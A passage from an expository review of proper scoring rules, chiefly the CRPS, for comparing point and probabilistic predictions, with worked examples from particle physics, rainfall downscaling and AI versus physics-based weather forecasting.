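$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{circ}}(P,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\alpha(\Theta,\theta)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\alpha(\Theta,\Theta')$$

where $\theta$ is the observed direction and $\Theta$ and $\Theta'$ are independent draws from the predictive distribution $P$. They prove that the score is proper. For a single predicted direction it equals the angular distance, so it also puts point predictions and distributions on a common scale.

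The circular score is not strictly proper, which matters for posteriors with two modes. Suppose a prediction puts half its probability on north and half on south. The average distance to any observed direction is $\pi/2$, and subtracting half the average distance between two draws, which is $\pi/4$, gives a score of $\pi/4$ for every outcome. As Grimit and colleagues note, a uniform prediction over the whole circle also always scores $\pi/4$. The score therefore cannot distinguish two equally likely opposite directions from complete ignorance.

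The discrete flow also has a much lower CRPS than the transformer on the three other quantities, none of which is periodic, so the flows' advantage doesn't depend on the angle alone.

### One training run and one simulator

The top-quark results come from a single training run per method. As a partial check, Baattrup and colleagues trained four versions of the discrete flow that differ in how they compute the density. Their CRPS for the angle averaged 0.543, and the standard deviation of 0.004 was about 1% of the gap to the transformer. Random variation in the flow's training is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although they did not repeat the transformer's training.

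All the training and test events come from the same simulation. The researchers have not tested the models on real collisions or on a more detailed detector simulation, and they did not tune the models exhaustively.

The two flows' CRPS values differ by less than 3%, but the continuous flow's coverage gap is almost four times the other flow's, because its regions contain the true value too rarely. Baattrup and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the continuous flow's densities are calculated approximately. The coverage check uses these densities and the CRPS uses only samples, so the samples could be better than the coverage gap implies. The gap of 0.0886 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's stated procedure, because conformal calibration on 1,000 events should have brought it close to 0.01 for any model, as it did in the synthetic benchmark.

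### Rainfall maps

Many detailed rainfall maps are consistent with one coarse weather map. In *RainAtlas*, Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn maps with a 24-kilometre grid into maps with a 2-kilometre grid, using observations from the United States, Europe and East Asia. They compare the MAE of deterministic methods directly with the CRPS of generative models, which they estimate with the fair score on eight samples.

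| Method | Test maps chosen to favour heavy rain (mm) | Randomly chosen test maps (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation (MAE) | 0.790 | 0.127 |
| Deterministic network (MAE) | 0.650 | 0.079 |
| Diffusion model (CRPS) | 0.529 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion added to the deterministic network (CRPS) | 0.545 | 0.071 |
| One-step generative model (CRPS) | 0.538 | 0.074 |
| SerpentFlow (CRPS) | 0.575 | 0.088 |

Every generative model beats the deterministic network in all three regions on the wetter maps, but SerpentFlow loses to it in all three on the randomly chosen maps. This loss shows that a generative model can rank below a deterministic one on the common scale. SerpentFlow trains without matched pairs of coarse and fine maps, so it has less information to learn from than the other models.

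The gains are also much smaller than in the synthetic benchmark. The diffusion model's score is 19% below the deterministic network's on the wetter maps and 12% below it on the random ones. More than 80% of the grid cells in the random maps are dry, and knowing the full distribution improves the score little when the outcome is nearly always the same. *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) similarly finds that diffusion models improve on a deterministic model most clearly for the most extreme rainfall. For light rain, which the deterministic model already captures well, the diffusion models' samples can be too spread out.

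A detailed rain map can have large errors just because a storm is slightly out of place. To reduce this effect, Lemaire and colleagues also averaged the maps over larger squares, up to 24 kilometres wide, and the rankings stayed the same. Some of their results come from only one or two training runs instead of the planned three.

*RainAtlas* does not report RMSE, so it cannot show whether the ranking reverses. Defez, Quarenghi and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale-Adaptive Framework for Joint Spatiotemporal Super-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, do find a reversal for hourly rainfall in France. On a scale where 1 is 55 millimetres per hour, they report:

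| Prediction | Mean squared error | MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | 0.00281 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 |
| Generative model, one sample | 0.00530 | 0.0181 | – |
| Generative model, average of 8 samples | 0.00393 | 0.0158 | – |
| Generative model, all 8 samples | – | – | 0.0122 |

Averaging the samples doesn't remove the reversal here. Defez and colleagues calculate that using only eight samples explains about 0.0002 of the excess squared error, and the rest arises because the samples are not centred on the best prediction. Their generative model therefore gives a worse single prediction but a better distribution. That distribution is still too narrow, since the observed value falls outside the range of the eight samples in 33% of pixels, compared with the 22% expected of a perfect model.

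The generative model's CRPS is 10% below the deterministic model's, but this understates its advantage because Defez and colleagues used the plug-in estimate, which is too high for a small ensemble. The CRPS is an average-error term minus a spread term. The average-error term is the MAE of one sample, 0.0181, and the plug-in CRPS is 0.0122, so the spread term is 0.0059. Correcting that term for eight samples raises it to 0.0067 and lowers the CRPS to 0.0114, which is 16% below the deterministic model's.

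## Is it fair to score a single number against a whole distribution?

Comparing a regression model's MAE with a generative model's CRPS treats the regression model's prediction as certain. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison.

### The case for the common scale

Suppose the forecast minimum for tonight is 1 °C, and a fruit grower must decide whether to protect her trees from frost. Protecting them on a night without frost wastes 1 unit of money, and leaving them unprotected in a frost loses 10. If the errors of such forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the probability of frost is 31%. Her expected loss is then 0.7 if she protects the trees and 3.1 if she doesn't. A grower who treats the 1 °C as certain leaves them unprotected.

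The CRPS adds up the losses from decisions about whether to act. Suppose a user needs to act if the quantity is at most $z$, and loses $c$ by acting needlessly and $1-c$ by failing to act when needed. She does best by acting whenever the predicted probability $F(z)$ is at least $c$. Averaging her loss over all values of $c$ between 0 and 1, and integrating over all thresholds $z$, gives half the CRPS. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019) expresses the score this way, apart from a constant factor.

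A single number implies a probability of 0 or 1 at every threshold, so all users with the same threshold make the same decision, whatever their costs. If they have no other information, this leaves them worse off, so it is fair for a model that gives no uncertainty to score worse.

### How much of the gap is a missing error bar?

Many users have more information than the single prediction, such as an archive of past predictions and outcomes that shows how large the errors usually are. For them, the gap between the single prediction's MAE and the distribution's CRPS reflects both poorer information and the lack of an error bar that they could have added themselves.

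If a point model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, its MAE is 1.60. Putting a normal distribution of that width around each prediction lowers the score to 1.13, although it adds no information about any particular day. A calibrated probabilistic model whose errors are 41% larger, with a standard deviation of 2.83 degrees, also scores 1.60. If the temperature itself has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the point model accounts for three quarters of its variance and the probabilistic model for half.

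Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) give figures that separate the two parts of the gap in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*. They took single-number weather forecasts, learned error bars from several years of past forecasts and outcomes, and scored the results on the following two years. HRES is the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the ensemble is 51 runs of the centre's forecasting system.

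| Forecast | Temperature, 3 days ahead (K): single number | Temperature: distribution | Rain, 1 day ahead (mm): single number | Rain: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the time of year | 2.904 | 2.038 | 2.187 | 1.242 |
| Early neural network | 2.365 | 1.671 | – | – |
| HRES | 0.998 | 0.736 | 1.125 | 0.732 |
| ECMWF ensemble | – | 0.696 | – | 0.752 |

For temperature, the ensemble leads HRES by 0.302, but adding error bars to HRES removes 87% of that lead. At five days, error bars remove 77% of the lead, so the ensemble's extra information matters more at longer range. The common scale can also rank forecasts misleadingly. The seasonal average with error bars (2.038) beats the neural network without them (2.365), even though the network is clearly better when both have them.

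For rain at Frankfurt airport, HRES with error bars even beats the ensemble. Walz and colleagues attribute this largely to comparing the ensemble's values for grid cells with measurements at a single station. Learning HRES's error bars from past data also corrects such systematic differences, but the ensemble received no correction. Correcting only HRES can therefore make the comparison unfair to the ensemble instead.

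Another problem with the common scale is that it scores any single-number prediction as a median. A regression trained on squared error reports a mean, which makes its score 6% worse in the waiting-time example above. Arnold and colleagues recommend scoring a single number by a measure that suits its target, such as squared error for a mean. But a physics-based weather model has no declared target, and learned models have different ones. GraphCast's developers trained it on squared error, while Pangu-Weather's developers used absolute error. The evaluator's choice of error measure may therefore favour one of the models.

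### Turning single numbers into distributions

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) propose using the same method to add error bars to every model's predictions, then scoring the resulting distributions. They call the average score the potential CRPS.

The method is isotonic distributional regression. It assumes that a higher prediction never makes low outcomes more likely, so at any threshold $z$ the probability of an outcome of at most $z$ can only fall or stay level as the prediction rises. Among all distributions that satisfy this condition, it finds those with the lowest average CRPS on the data. Since the CRPS is a sum over thresholds, the calculation can treat each threshold separately:

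1. Sort the cases by prediction, and mark each one 1 if its outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Wherever a case has a lower value than the next one, which violates the assumption, replace both with their average.
3. Continue merging neighbouring groups, weighted by size, until the values never rise.

The values that remain are the fitted probabilities. For $n$ cases with different predictions, sorted in increasing order, they equal

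$$\hat F_i(z)=\min_{k\le i}\;\max_{j\ge i}\;\frac{1}{j-k+1}\sum_{l=k}^{j}\mathbf{1}\{y_l\le z\}$$

The values change only at thresholds where an outcome occurred, so repeating the steps at those thresholds gives a full distribution for every case. Here is the calculation for four rainfall predictions, with the middle columns showing a threshold of 5 millimetres:

| Prediction (mm) | Outcome (mm) | At most 5? | Fitted probability | Fitted distribution | CRPS (mm) |
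|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 for certain | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 4 or 6, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 4 or 6, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 for certain | 0 |

The potential CRPS is the average of the last column, 0.25 millimetres, while the MAE of the original predictions is 1.5 millimetres. Henzi and colleagues prove that the solution is unique. They also prove that the same distributions are the best possible under weighted versions of the CRPS and under the quantile loss at every level, so the result is not specific to the CRPS.

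### What the potential CRPS ignores

The fit uses only the order of the predictions, so any strictly increasing transformation of them leaves the potential CRPS unchanged. Predictions of 10, 30, 50 and 80 millimetres would also score 0.25 in the example, even though they are far too high. The score is zero exactly when the outcome never falls as the prediction rises.

It also has an upper limit, because the fit can always give every case the overall distribution of outcomes. That distribution scores half the Gini mean difference of the outcomes (1.81 in the example). A model whose predictions run in exactly the opposite order to the outcomes scores at this limit, although a user who noticed the pattern could predict perfectly.

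Arnold and colleagues use the same regression to split an average CRPS into miscalibration, discrimination (how well the predictions separate high outcomes from low ones) and the uncertainty of the outcomes. The average CRPS equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, which for the four predictions treated as certain is 1.25 − 1.56 + 1.81 = 1.50. The potential CRPS leaves out the miscalibration, so it is 0.25.

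Gneiting and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 simulated cases. A weather state $W$ is uniform between 0 and 10, and the outcome has a skewed distribution that depends on $W$. One of four imaginary models outputs $W$ itself, and the other three output the mean, median and 90% quantile of the outcome given $W$, respectively. All four outputs rise with $W$, so they contain the same information.

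| Model output | RMSE | MAE | Quantile loss at 0.9 | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the three error measures is lowest for the model that happens to report the matching quantity. The potential CRPS is the same for all the models because they are equally informative, but it does not show which of them someone could use without further work.

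The score is optimistic because the regression is fitted to the same outcomes it is scored on. In the rainfall example, the lowest and highest predictions received perfect distributions because the outcomes were already known. Even a model that outputs random numbers will usually get a better potential CRPS than one that outputs a constant, because the fit picks up accidental patterns. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) shows that the error of the fitted distributions shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$ in the number of cases $n$, so eight times as many cases reduce it to about a quarter. The optimism should shrink at a similar rate. Gneiting and colleagues recommend using hundreds to a few thousand cases, since larger sets make the computation slow.

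A single number also doesn't show which days are unusually uncertain, so two days with the same prediction get the same distribution, even if one has settled weather and the other an approaching storm. Strictly, the assumption behind the regression fails if the true distributions are normal with different widths, because their CDFs then cross. Walz and colleagues argue that the violation is minor when the widths are similar, because the CDFs then cross far out in a tail.

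### Weather models with equal error bars

Gneiting and colleagues applied the potential CRPS to WeatherBench 2, a public archive of weather forecasts. They compared two neural networks, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with HRES. The test covered pressure, temperature and wind speed near the surface, one to ten days ahead, with about 730 forecasts at each of 29,040 grid points in 2020. They fitted a separate regression for each model, variable, grid point and lead time.

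In the cleanest comparison, all three models started from ECMWF's operational estimate of the state of the atmosphere, which also served as the truth for scoring. GraphCast had the best score for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind speed but lost to it for temperature.

This version of GraphCast may have had an advantage. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* that GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned this version on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year. Another version, which starts from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, does not have this overlap. It also generally beat HRES for pressure and wind speed with either of the two estimates that Gneiting and colleagues took as the truth. For temperature, whether it beat HRES depended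 on the estimate and the lead time, and the difference was not statistically significant at very many grid points.

HRES's potential CRPS also closely predicted how well a real ensemble did. Gneiting and colleagues compared it with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble at each grid point. The correlation was close to 1, and the two scores were nearly the same size. The potential CRPS was slightly too low one day ahead and too high at seven and ten days.

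They explain the match by two opposing effects. The regression has the advantage of being fitted to the outcomes, while the ensemble contains information about current conditions that a single number lacks, and that information matters more at longer lead times. The agreement therefore arises partly because these effects cancel, and they may not cancel as closely for other models. Some correlation is also to be expected because weather is harder to predict in some places than in others, whatever the method.

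### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, build an ensemble from a single-number model. They collect nine forecasts for the same day, started 12 hours apart, and score them as one ensemble using the fair CRPS. A five-day ensemble contains forecasts made between three and seven days ahead. Some of them start later than the nominal starting time, so the method works only in retrospect.

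GraphCast had a clearly lower RMSE than Pangu-Weather, and the gap widened at longer lead times. But in the lagged ensembles, the two models and HRES had almost the same CRPS. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that GraphCast's RMSE was low because it was trained on forecasts up to three days ahead. Squared error over such long periods rewards predicting the conditional mean, which smooths away detail that the model can't predict.

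To test this, they trained another neural network on forecasts of increasing length, from 6 hours to almost three days. Its RMSE fell substantially, but its CRPS improved much less because the ensemble lost spread.

Some of this smoothing does not affect the potential CRPS. If training moves every prediction at a location 20% closer to the local average, the predictions stay in the same order, so the potential CRPS does not change. But a lagged ensemble loses 20% of its spread, so it better indicates whether a model could produce a realistic ensemble. This may help explain why GraphCast leads on the potential CRPS but not here, although Brenowitz and colleagues scored variables higher in the atmosphere.

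Lagged ensembles score better than ECMWF's operational ensemble on average, because some of their members have shorter lead times. Gneiting and colleagues consider this bias a serious weakness and argue that the potential CRPS, which uses only forecasts at the lead time in question, is a much closer proxy. Brenowitz and colleagues warn that their benchmark may favour deterministic models over models that generate their own ensembles, and recommend scoring complete ensemble systems in the ordinary way.

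### Extreme weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that HRES predicts record-breaking weather better than learned models do. They scored the models only when a record occurred, which favours models that predict records often. A model that predicted a record every day would never miss one, and its false alarms would not count.

Biegert and colleagues avoid this problem with a weighted potential CRPS. After the same regression step, they integrate the squared gap only over thresholds above an extreme value $t$:

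$$\int_t^\infty\bigl(\hat F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2dz$$

The score includes every day, so probability placed above $t$ on an ordinary day also raises it. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for monthly records of every variable at every lead time. The ranking of the models changed little between ordinary and extreme thresholds. But the differences at individual locations were small. In about 97% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, no model was significantly better than all the others when the threshold was the historical 99th percentile.

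*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026) compares the evaluation methods within one experiment. The learned models predict extremes too rarely, so their errors are mostly misses, while the physics-based model's errors are mostly false alarms. Scoring only observed extremes therefore tends to favour the physics-based model, while weighted scores generally favour the learned ones. Biegert and colleagues attribute the different rankings mainly to miscalibration, which the potential CRPS removes.

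Optimism is a bigger problem for extremes because there are few cases of them. Biegert and colleagues also fitted the regression for Pangu-Weather and HRES to data from 2018 and 2019 and scored it on 2020. For extreme pressure one day ahead, the scores were about six times as high as when they fitted and scored on the same data. The increase was similar for both models, so their ranking stayed largely the same. The approach can't compare the models on new records, because distributions fitted to past outcomes give no probability to values beyond them and both models therefore get the same score.

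### The model as delivered or the information in its output

Someone who will use a model's output directly should compare the regression model's MAE with the generative model's CRPS, because the regression model gives her no estimate of uncertainty and the score should reflect that. A researcher who wants to know which model extracts more information from the same inputs should first calibrate all of them in the same way, including the generative ones, preferably on separate data. If she compares a regression model's potential CRPS with a generative model's raw CRPS, she has corrected only the regression model.

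*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) follows this approach for rainfall in Africa. They calibrated GraphCast, two learned ensemble models and ECMWF's ensemble by isotonic regression, holding out two years at a time for scoring. GraphCast then did almost as well as FGN, one of the learned ensembles. Where they differed significantly from ECMWF's ensemble, both improved on it by a median of about 5%, but FGN's gains were significant over a larger area at longer lead times.

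The near-tie concerns rainfall at single locations and does not mean that the ensemble's members are redundant. Nath and colleagues applied the regression to each ensemble's mean, which discards the members' information about the uncertainty on a particular day.

The distinction also applies to the synthetic benchmark in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead*, where the conditional mean is the same for every input. The best error bar for the regression model is therefore the overall distribution of outcomes, and adding it would close about two thirds of the score gap between that model and the flow. The remaining third comes from information the model lost by averaging the two modes, which can't be recovered from its output.

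## What counts as a good score, and what can it hide?

Arnold and colleagues report an average CRPS of 1.75 for predictions of Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars, and 0.35 for predictions of wine quality ratings. The two quantities have different units and spreads, so to judge each score, an analyst needs to compare it with the score of a prediction that uses no input and with the best score that the input allows.

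### The zero of the scale

The best prediction that uses no input is the overall distribution of the outcomes, which, as noted earlier, scores half their Gini mean difference. For $N$ outcomes sorted from $y_{(1)}$ to $y_{(N)}$, this is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(2i-N-1)\,y_{(i)}$$

For the four rainfall outcomes in the previous section (0, 4, 6 and 9 millimetres), this gives 29/16 = 1.81. The skill score measures the improvement on this reference:

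$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{average CRPS}}{\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A model that is certain and always right has a skill of 100%, and one that does no better than the overall distribution has a skill of 0%. The overall distribution has a CRPS of 4.76 for the house prices and 0.43 for the wines, so the skills are 63% and 19%. The house-price predictions are more skilful, despite their higher CRPS.

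Skill can also be negative, and regression models are at a disadvantage. If the outcomes are normal, always predicting their median gives a skill of −41%. If the errors are normal too, a regression model needs to explain more than half the variance of the outcomes to have positive skill. In the synthetic benchmark with two modes, the regression model's skill is −49% and the flow's is 23%. The flow is nearly perfect on this benchmark, so a skill of only 23% can be close to the maximum.

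### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Hersbach's decomposition of the average CRPS separates poor calibration from a lack of information. It applies to ensembles with $m$ sorted members. Between member $\ell$ and the next, the predicted CDF is $\ell/m$. Let $g_\ell$ be the average width of that gap over all cases, and let $o_\ell$ be the share of its total length that lies above the outcomes. This share is the observed frequency with which the outcome was below a threshold in the gap. The same algebra as in the proof of propriety gives

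$$\text{average CRPS}=\sum_\ell g_\ell\Bigl(\frac{\ell}{m}-o_\ell\Bigr)^2+\sum_\ell g_\ell\,o_\ell(1-o_\ell)$$

Outcomes outside the ensemble add two outer terms of the same form. The first sum is the reliability term, which is zero if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Hersbach calls the zero-skill reference the uncertainty and defines the resolution as the uncertainty minus the second sum. The average CRPS is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

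For the ensemble of 2, 4 and 9 millimetres and an outcome of 5, the two sums are 0.311 and 0.800, which add up to the CRPS of 1.111. The split is informative only over many days.

Different methods can give very different estimates of miscalibration. For rain forecasts at Frankfurt airport, whose average CRPS is 0.75, Arnold and colleagues find a reliability term of 0.08 with a slightly modified version of Hersbach's formula and 0.34 with their own method, based on isotonic regression. Under a third method, which compares only cases with identical forecasts, the entire 0.75 counts as miscalibration because nearly every forecast is different. Hersbach's resolution term is only a remainder, so it can be negative, and it can be nonzero even for a forecaster who issues the same distribution every day.

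Leutbecher (2016) warns in *Ensemble Verification II*, a set of course slides from the European Centre, that the components of the CRPS do not average across samples, although the CRPS itself does. If forecasts are too warm in summer and too cold in winter, the errors can partly cancel in the reliability term for the whole year.

*Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) shows that a similar cancellation can make exaggerated forecasts of normally distributed variables look perfectly reliable. Suppose that half the variance in daily temperature is predictable. A forecaster exaggerates every predicted departure from the seasonal average by half, then widens her distributions just enough to cover the extra error. Temperatures still fall below each of her quantiles as often as she claims, so her reliability term is zero. But her expected CRPS is 12% higher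 than it could be, and Hersbach's formula attributes the whole increase to reduced resolution. Isotonic regression would detect the problem, because it checks how outcomes vary with the forecast.

### A model that ignores its input

A generative model has undergone conditional collapse if it outputs the overall distribution of outcomes whatever its input. Dumbre and Dube (2026) show in *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* that common tests can give such a model a good score.

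One study examined models that replace a slow simulation of particle collisions. When a quark or gluon leaves a collision, it produces a jet of particles that a detector records. Given the original particle's type, momentum and direction, and the number of simultaneous collisions, the models predict four properties of the jet: its momentum relative to the original particle's, its mass relative to its own momentum, and its shifts in two angles. The study used about 10.8 million simulated particle-jet pairs from the CMS experiment at CERN.

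Dumbre and Dube trained a continuous flow and a mixture density network with eight normal components. They compared both with a sampler that ignores the input and draws from the overall distribution. Physicists often judge such models by comparing histograms of predicted and true values over all events. Dumbre and Dube did this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which is the unsquared area between two CDFs.

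The sampler beat the mixture network on all four quantities, under both measures, in each of three random splits of the data. The network's divergences were between 3.65 and 22.39 times as large as the sampler's. These ratios are high partly because the sampler's divergences are close to zero. The flow did better than the network but lost to the sampler on both angles in every split. On the other two quantities, the winner varied between splits.

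The CRPS compares each prediction with the outcome of the same event, so it gives the sampler a skill of zero. Both trained models have positive skill on all four quantities. Their skill is about 29% for the jet's mass but only about 1% for one of the angles, because the input contains little information about that angle. Dumbre and Dube scored 200,000 test events. With a much smaller test set, chance could easily hide a difference as small as 1%.

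The histograms also show that the mixture network reproduced the overall distributions worse than the flow in every comparison, yet the two models' average CRPS values, as a share of the zero-skill reference, differed by at most 0.0007. An evaluator who cares about the overall distributions therefore needs to check the histograms as well as the CRPS.

### Estimating the best achievable score

To find out how much skill the input allows, Dumbre and Dube looked for training events that closely resemble each test event:

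1. For each test event, find the $k$ training events with the most similar inputs, requiring the same particle type.
2. Treat the outcomes of those events as an ensemble and compute its fair CRPS.
3. Repeat for $k$ = 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and record the average distance to the farthest neighbour each time.
4. Fit a straight line to the score as a function of that distance, and extend it to a distance of zero.

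The neighbours' inputs differ from the test event's, so their outcomes come from a slightly blurred version of the true posterior. Because the CRPS is proper, this blurring cannot lower the expected score. For any fixed $k$, the expected score is therefore no lower than the best achievable one if the training and test events come from the same distribution.

The extrapolated value has no such guarantee. If the score rises with distance along a curve that gets steeper, a straight line extended to zero distance gives a value that is too low. Here the scores barely changed with distance, so extrapolation made little difference. The neighbour search also left out one input, the particle's angle around the beam. The trained models received it, which explains why they scored slightly better than the neighbours on momentum.

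Both models were within 0.005 of the estimated best score on every quantity, again as a share of the reference. This is strong evidence that they are near the limit for jet mass, but weaker evidence for the angle, where the best possible skill is only 1.3%. A simple lookup table that sorts the inputs into 17,280 cells and samples from the training outcomes in the matching cell supports the same conclusion. It achieved 98.8% of the flow's skill on jet mass and between 61% and 91% on the others. A larger network would therefore probably gain little, except perhaps on the quantity where the table achieved only 61%.

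Small errors in the method could easily produce false skill. If a test event is among its own neighbours, one member of the ensemble is exactly right, which lowers the score by 40% when there are five neighbours. Estimating the zero-skill reference from 50 random draws with the plug-in formula could add about 2 percentage points of skill to a model scored with the fair estimate. For one of the angles, this is more than the total skill available.

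### A broader test set gives higher skill

Suppose the outcome is a predictable part plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model scores 0.564 however much the predictable part varies, but the zero-skill reference's score grows with that variation. If the predictable part is also normal, a perfect model has a skill of 29% when the predictable part's standard deviation is 1, 68% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 10. Hersbach noted the same effect in weather forecasting, where a sample that combines Norway in January with Spain in March has a very large uncertainty term.

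Dumbre and Dube therefore also calculated skill within narrow bins of the particle's momentum, using a separate reference for each bin. The best achievable skill for jet mass fell from 28.7% to 10.1%. Other ways of binning gave different results:

| What the reference is allowed to know | Jet momentum | Jet mass | First angle | Second angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 28.7% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
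| The particle's momentum (14 bins) | 2.3% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Its angle to the beam (14 bins) | 3.4% | 27.9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Its momentum and type (84 bins) | 0.1% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

All these values are valid, but they measure different things. The 28.7% includes the benefit of knowing the particle's momentum, while the 10.1% measures what the rest of the input adds once the approximate momentum is known. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret unless the author states the reference and the range of inputs in the test set.

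### Overfitting that barely changes the score

You can't tell what went wrong from an average CRPS alone. Ruparell and colleagues note that a high CRPS can result from too much spread, too little spread, a constant bias or an occasional member that is far off. A good CRPS can also hide a problem, as with the two top-quark flows that had similar scores but very different coverage.

Dumbre and Dube found another example when they kept training the mixture network past its best logarithmic score on held-out data. Over the next 62 passes through the training data, that score worsened by 1.53%, while the CRPS worsened by only 0.18%.

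The logarithmic score has no natural zero, because changing the units of a quantity adds a constant to every score. Its increase of 0.046 could therefore be any percentage, depending on the units, so the percentage doesn't show that the logarithmic score is eight times as sensitive as the CRPS. The logarithmic score also covers all four quantities jointly, while the CRPS here is an average of four separate scores.

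If four independent normal predictions with the correct spread all become 10% too narrow, their combined logarithmic score rises by 0.048 and their average CRPS by 0.26%, both close to the observed changes. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes would then contain 86%. The network's errors may have been of a different kind, but the example shows that calibration can get noticeably worse while the CRPS barely changes.

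### Rare extremes

The CRPS barely changes when a forecast is wrong in the far tail or misses a rare mode, because in both cases the predicted and true CDFs differ only slightly. Suppose the true distribution is standard normal, and a forecaster predicts it exactly except that she moves the highest 1% of the probability down to the 99th percentile. Her forecast gives zero probability to anything higher, but its expected score is only 0.003% worse than the true distribution's.

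The CRPS penalizes false extremes just as lightly. If the forecaster replaces 1% of the true distribution with a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, her expected CRPS rises by 0.0004%. She then gives an outcome more than ten standard deviations above the mean a probability of about 1 in 20,000, when the true probability is less than 1 in $10^{23}$.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper score with finite expected values has this weakness. They use the same kind of mixture. The heavy-tailed distribution determines the mixture's tail however small its share, but as that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible value. A forecast can therefore have a nearly perfect average on any such score without having even roughly the right kind of tail. *Distributional Regression with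 Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats this warning for machine learning models that predict from tables of data.

The result concerns the limiting behaviour of the tail, such as how fast probabilities shrink as values grow. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which scores can assess.

Biegert and colleagues' score for extreme weather counted only the thresholds above an extreme value. More generally, an evaluator can give each threshold $z$ a weight $w(z)$:

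$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

The threshold-weighted score is proper for any non-negative weight $w$ that is fixed in advance. If the weight is 1 above some value $r$ and 0 below it, differences below $r$ do not affect the score, so it is no longer strictly proper. A weight that rises smoothly and is positive everywhere keeps it strictly proper.

With $r$ at the 99th percentile, the forecaster who rules out higher values scores 0.5% worse than the truth instead of 0.003%. The absolute difference is unchanged, but the percentage rises because the ordinary thresholds no longer contribute to the total. Weighting therefore makes tail errors easier to see in an average, but it does not add data about extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) tested how often different scores could tell a normal distribution from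 a Student t distribution with the same variance. Tests with weighted scores generally did no better than a test with the ordinary logarithmic score. This is because, if one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test compares their logarithmic scores on all the data.

### Why not score only the extreme cases?

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012, for example, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, although higher courts later cleared them. Judging forecasters this way favours those who predict extremes too often, as does scoring weather models only on record-breaking days. Lerch and colleagues measure the effect in a simulation.

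Each case in the simulation has a signal, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1/3. The outcome is normal with the signal as its mean and variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and predicts the correct distribution. The second forecaster always predicts the overall distribution of outcomes, and the extremist shifts every perfect forecast up by 2.5.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
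|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best when only the extreme cases are counted. Selecting cases by outcome multiplies the score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on what happened. If the true density is $g(y)$, the forecast that scores best then has a density proportional to $w(y)g(y)$. A forecaster scored only when the outcome exceeds 1.64 therefore does best by always predicting a value above 1.64. The threshold-weighted score, shown in the last column, uses every case and ranks the forecasters correctly.

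Even a perfect forecaster looks too cautious on the selected cases. When the outcome is 3, her forecasts are centred at 1 on average, because most of such an extreme value comes from unpredictable noise. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias for calibrated sales forecasts, which appear to underpredict extreme demand. The problem is smaller when outcomes are highly predictable. An evaluator can avoid it by selecting cases by the forecast instead, such as all the days when the forecaster predicted heavy rain.

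### When variable cases dominate the average

The best achievable CRPS grows with the spread of the outcome, so an average over calm and volatile cases depends mostly on the volatile ones. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) illustrates this with two normal outcomes that have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. The same relative error raises the CRPS ten times as much for the second outcome as for the first.

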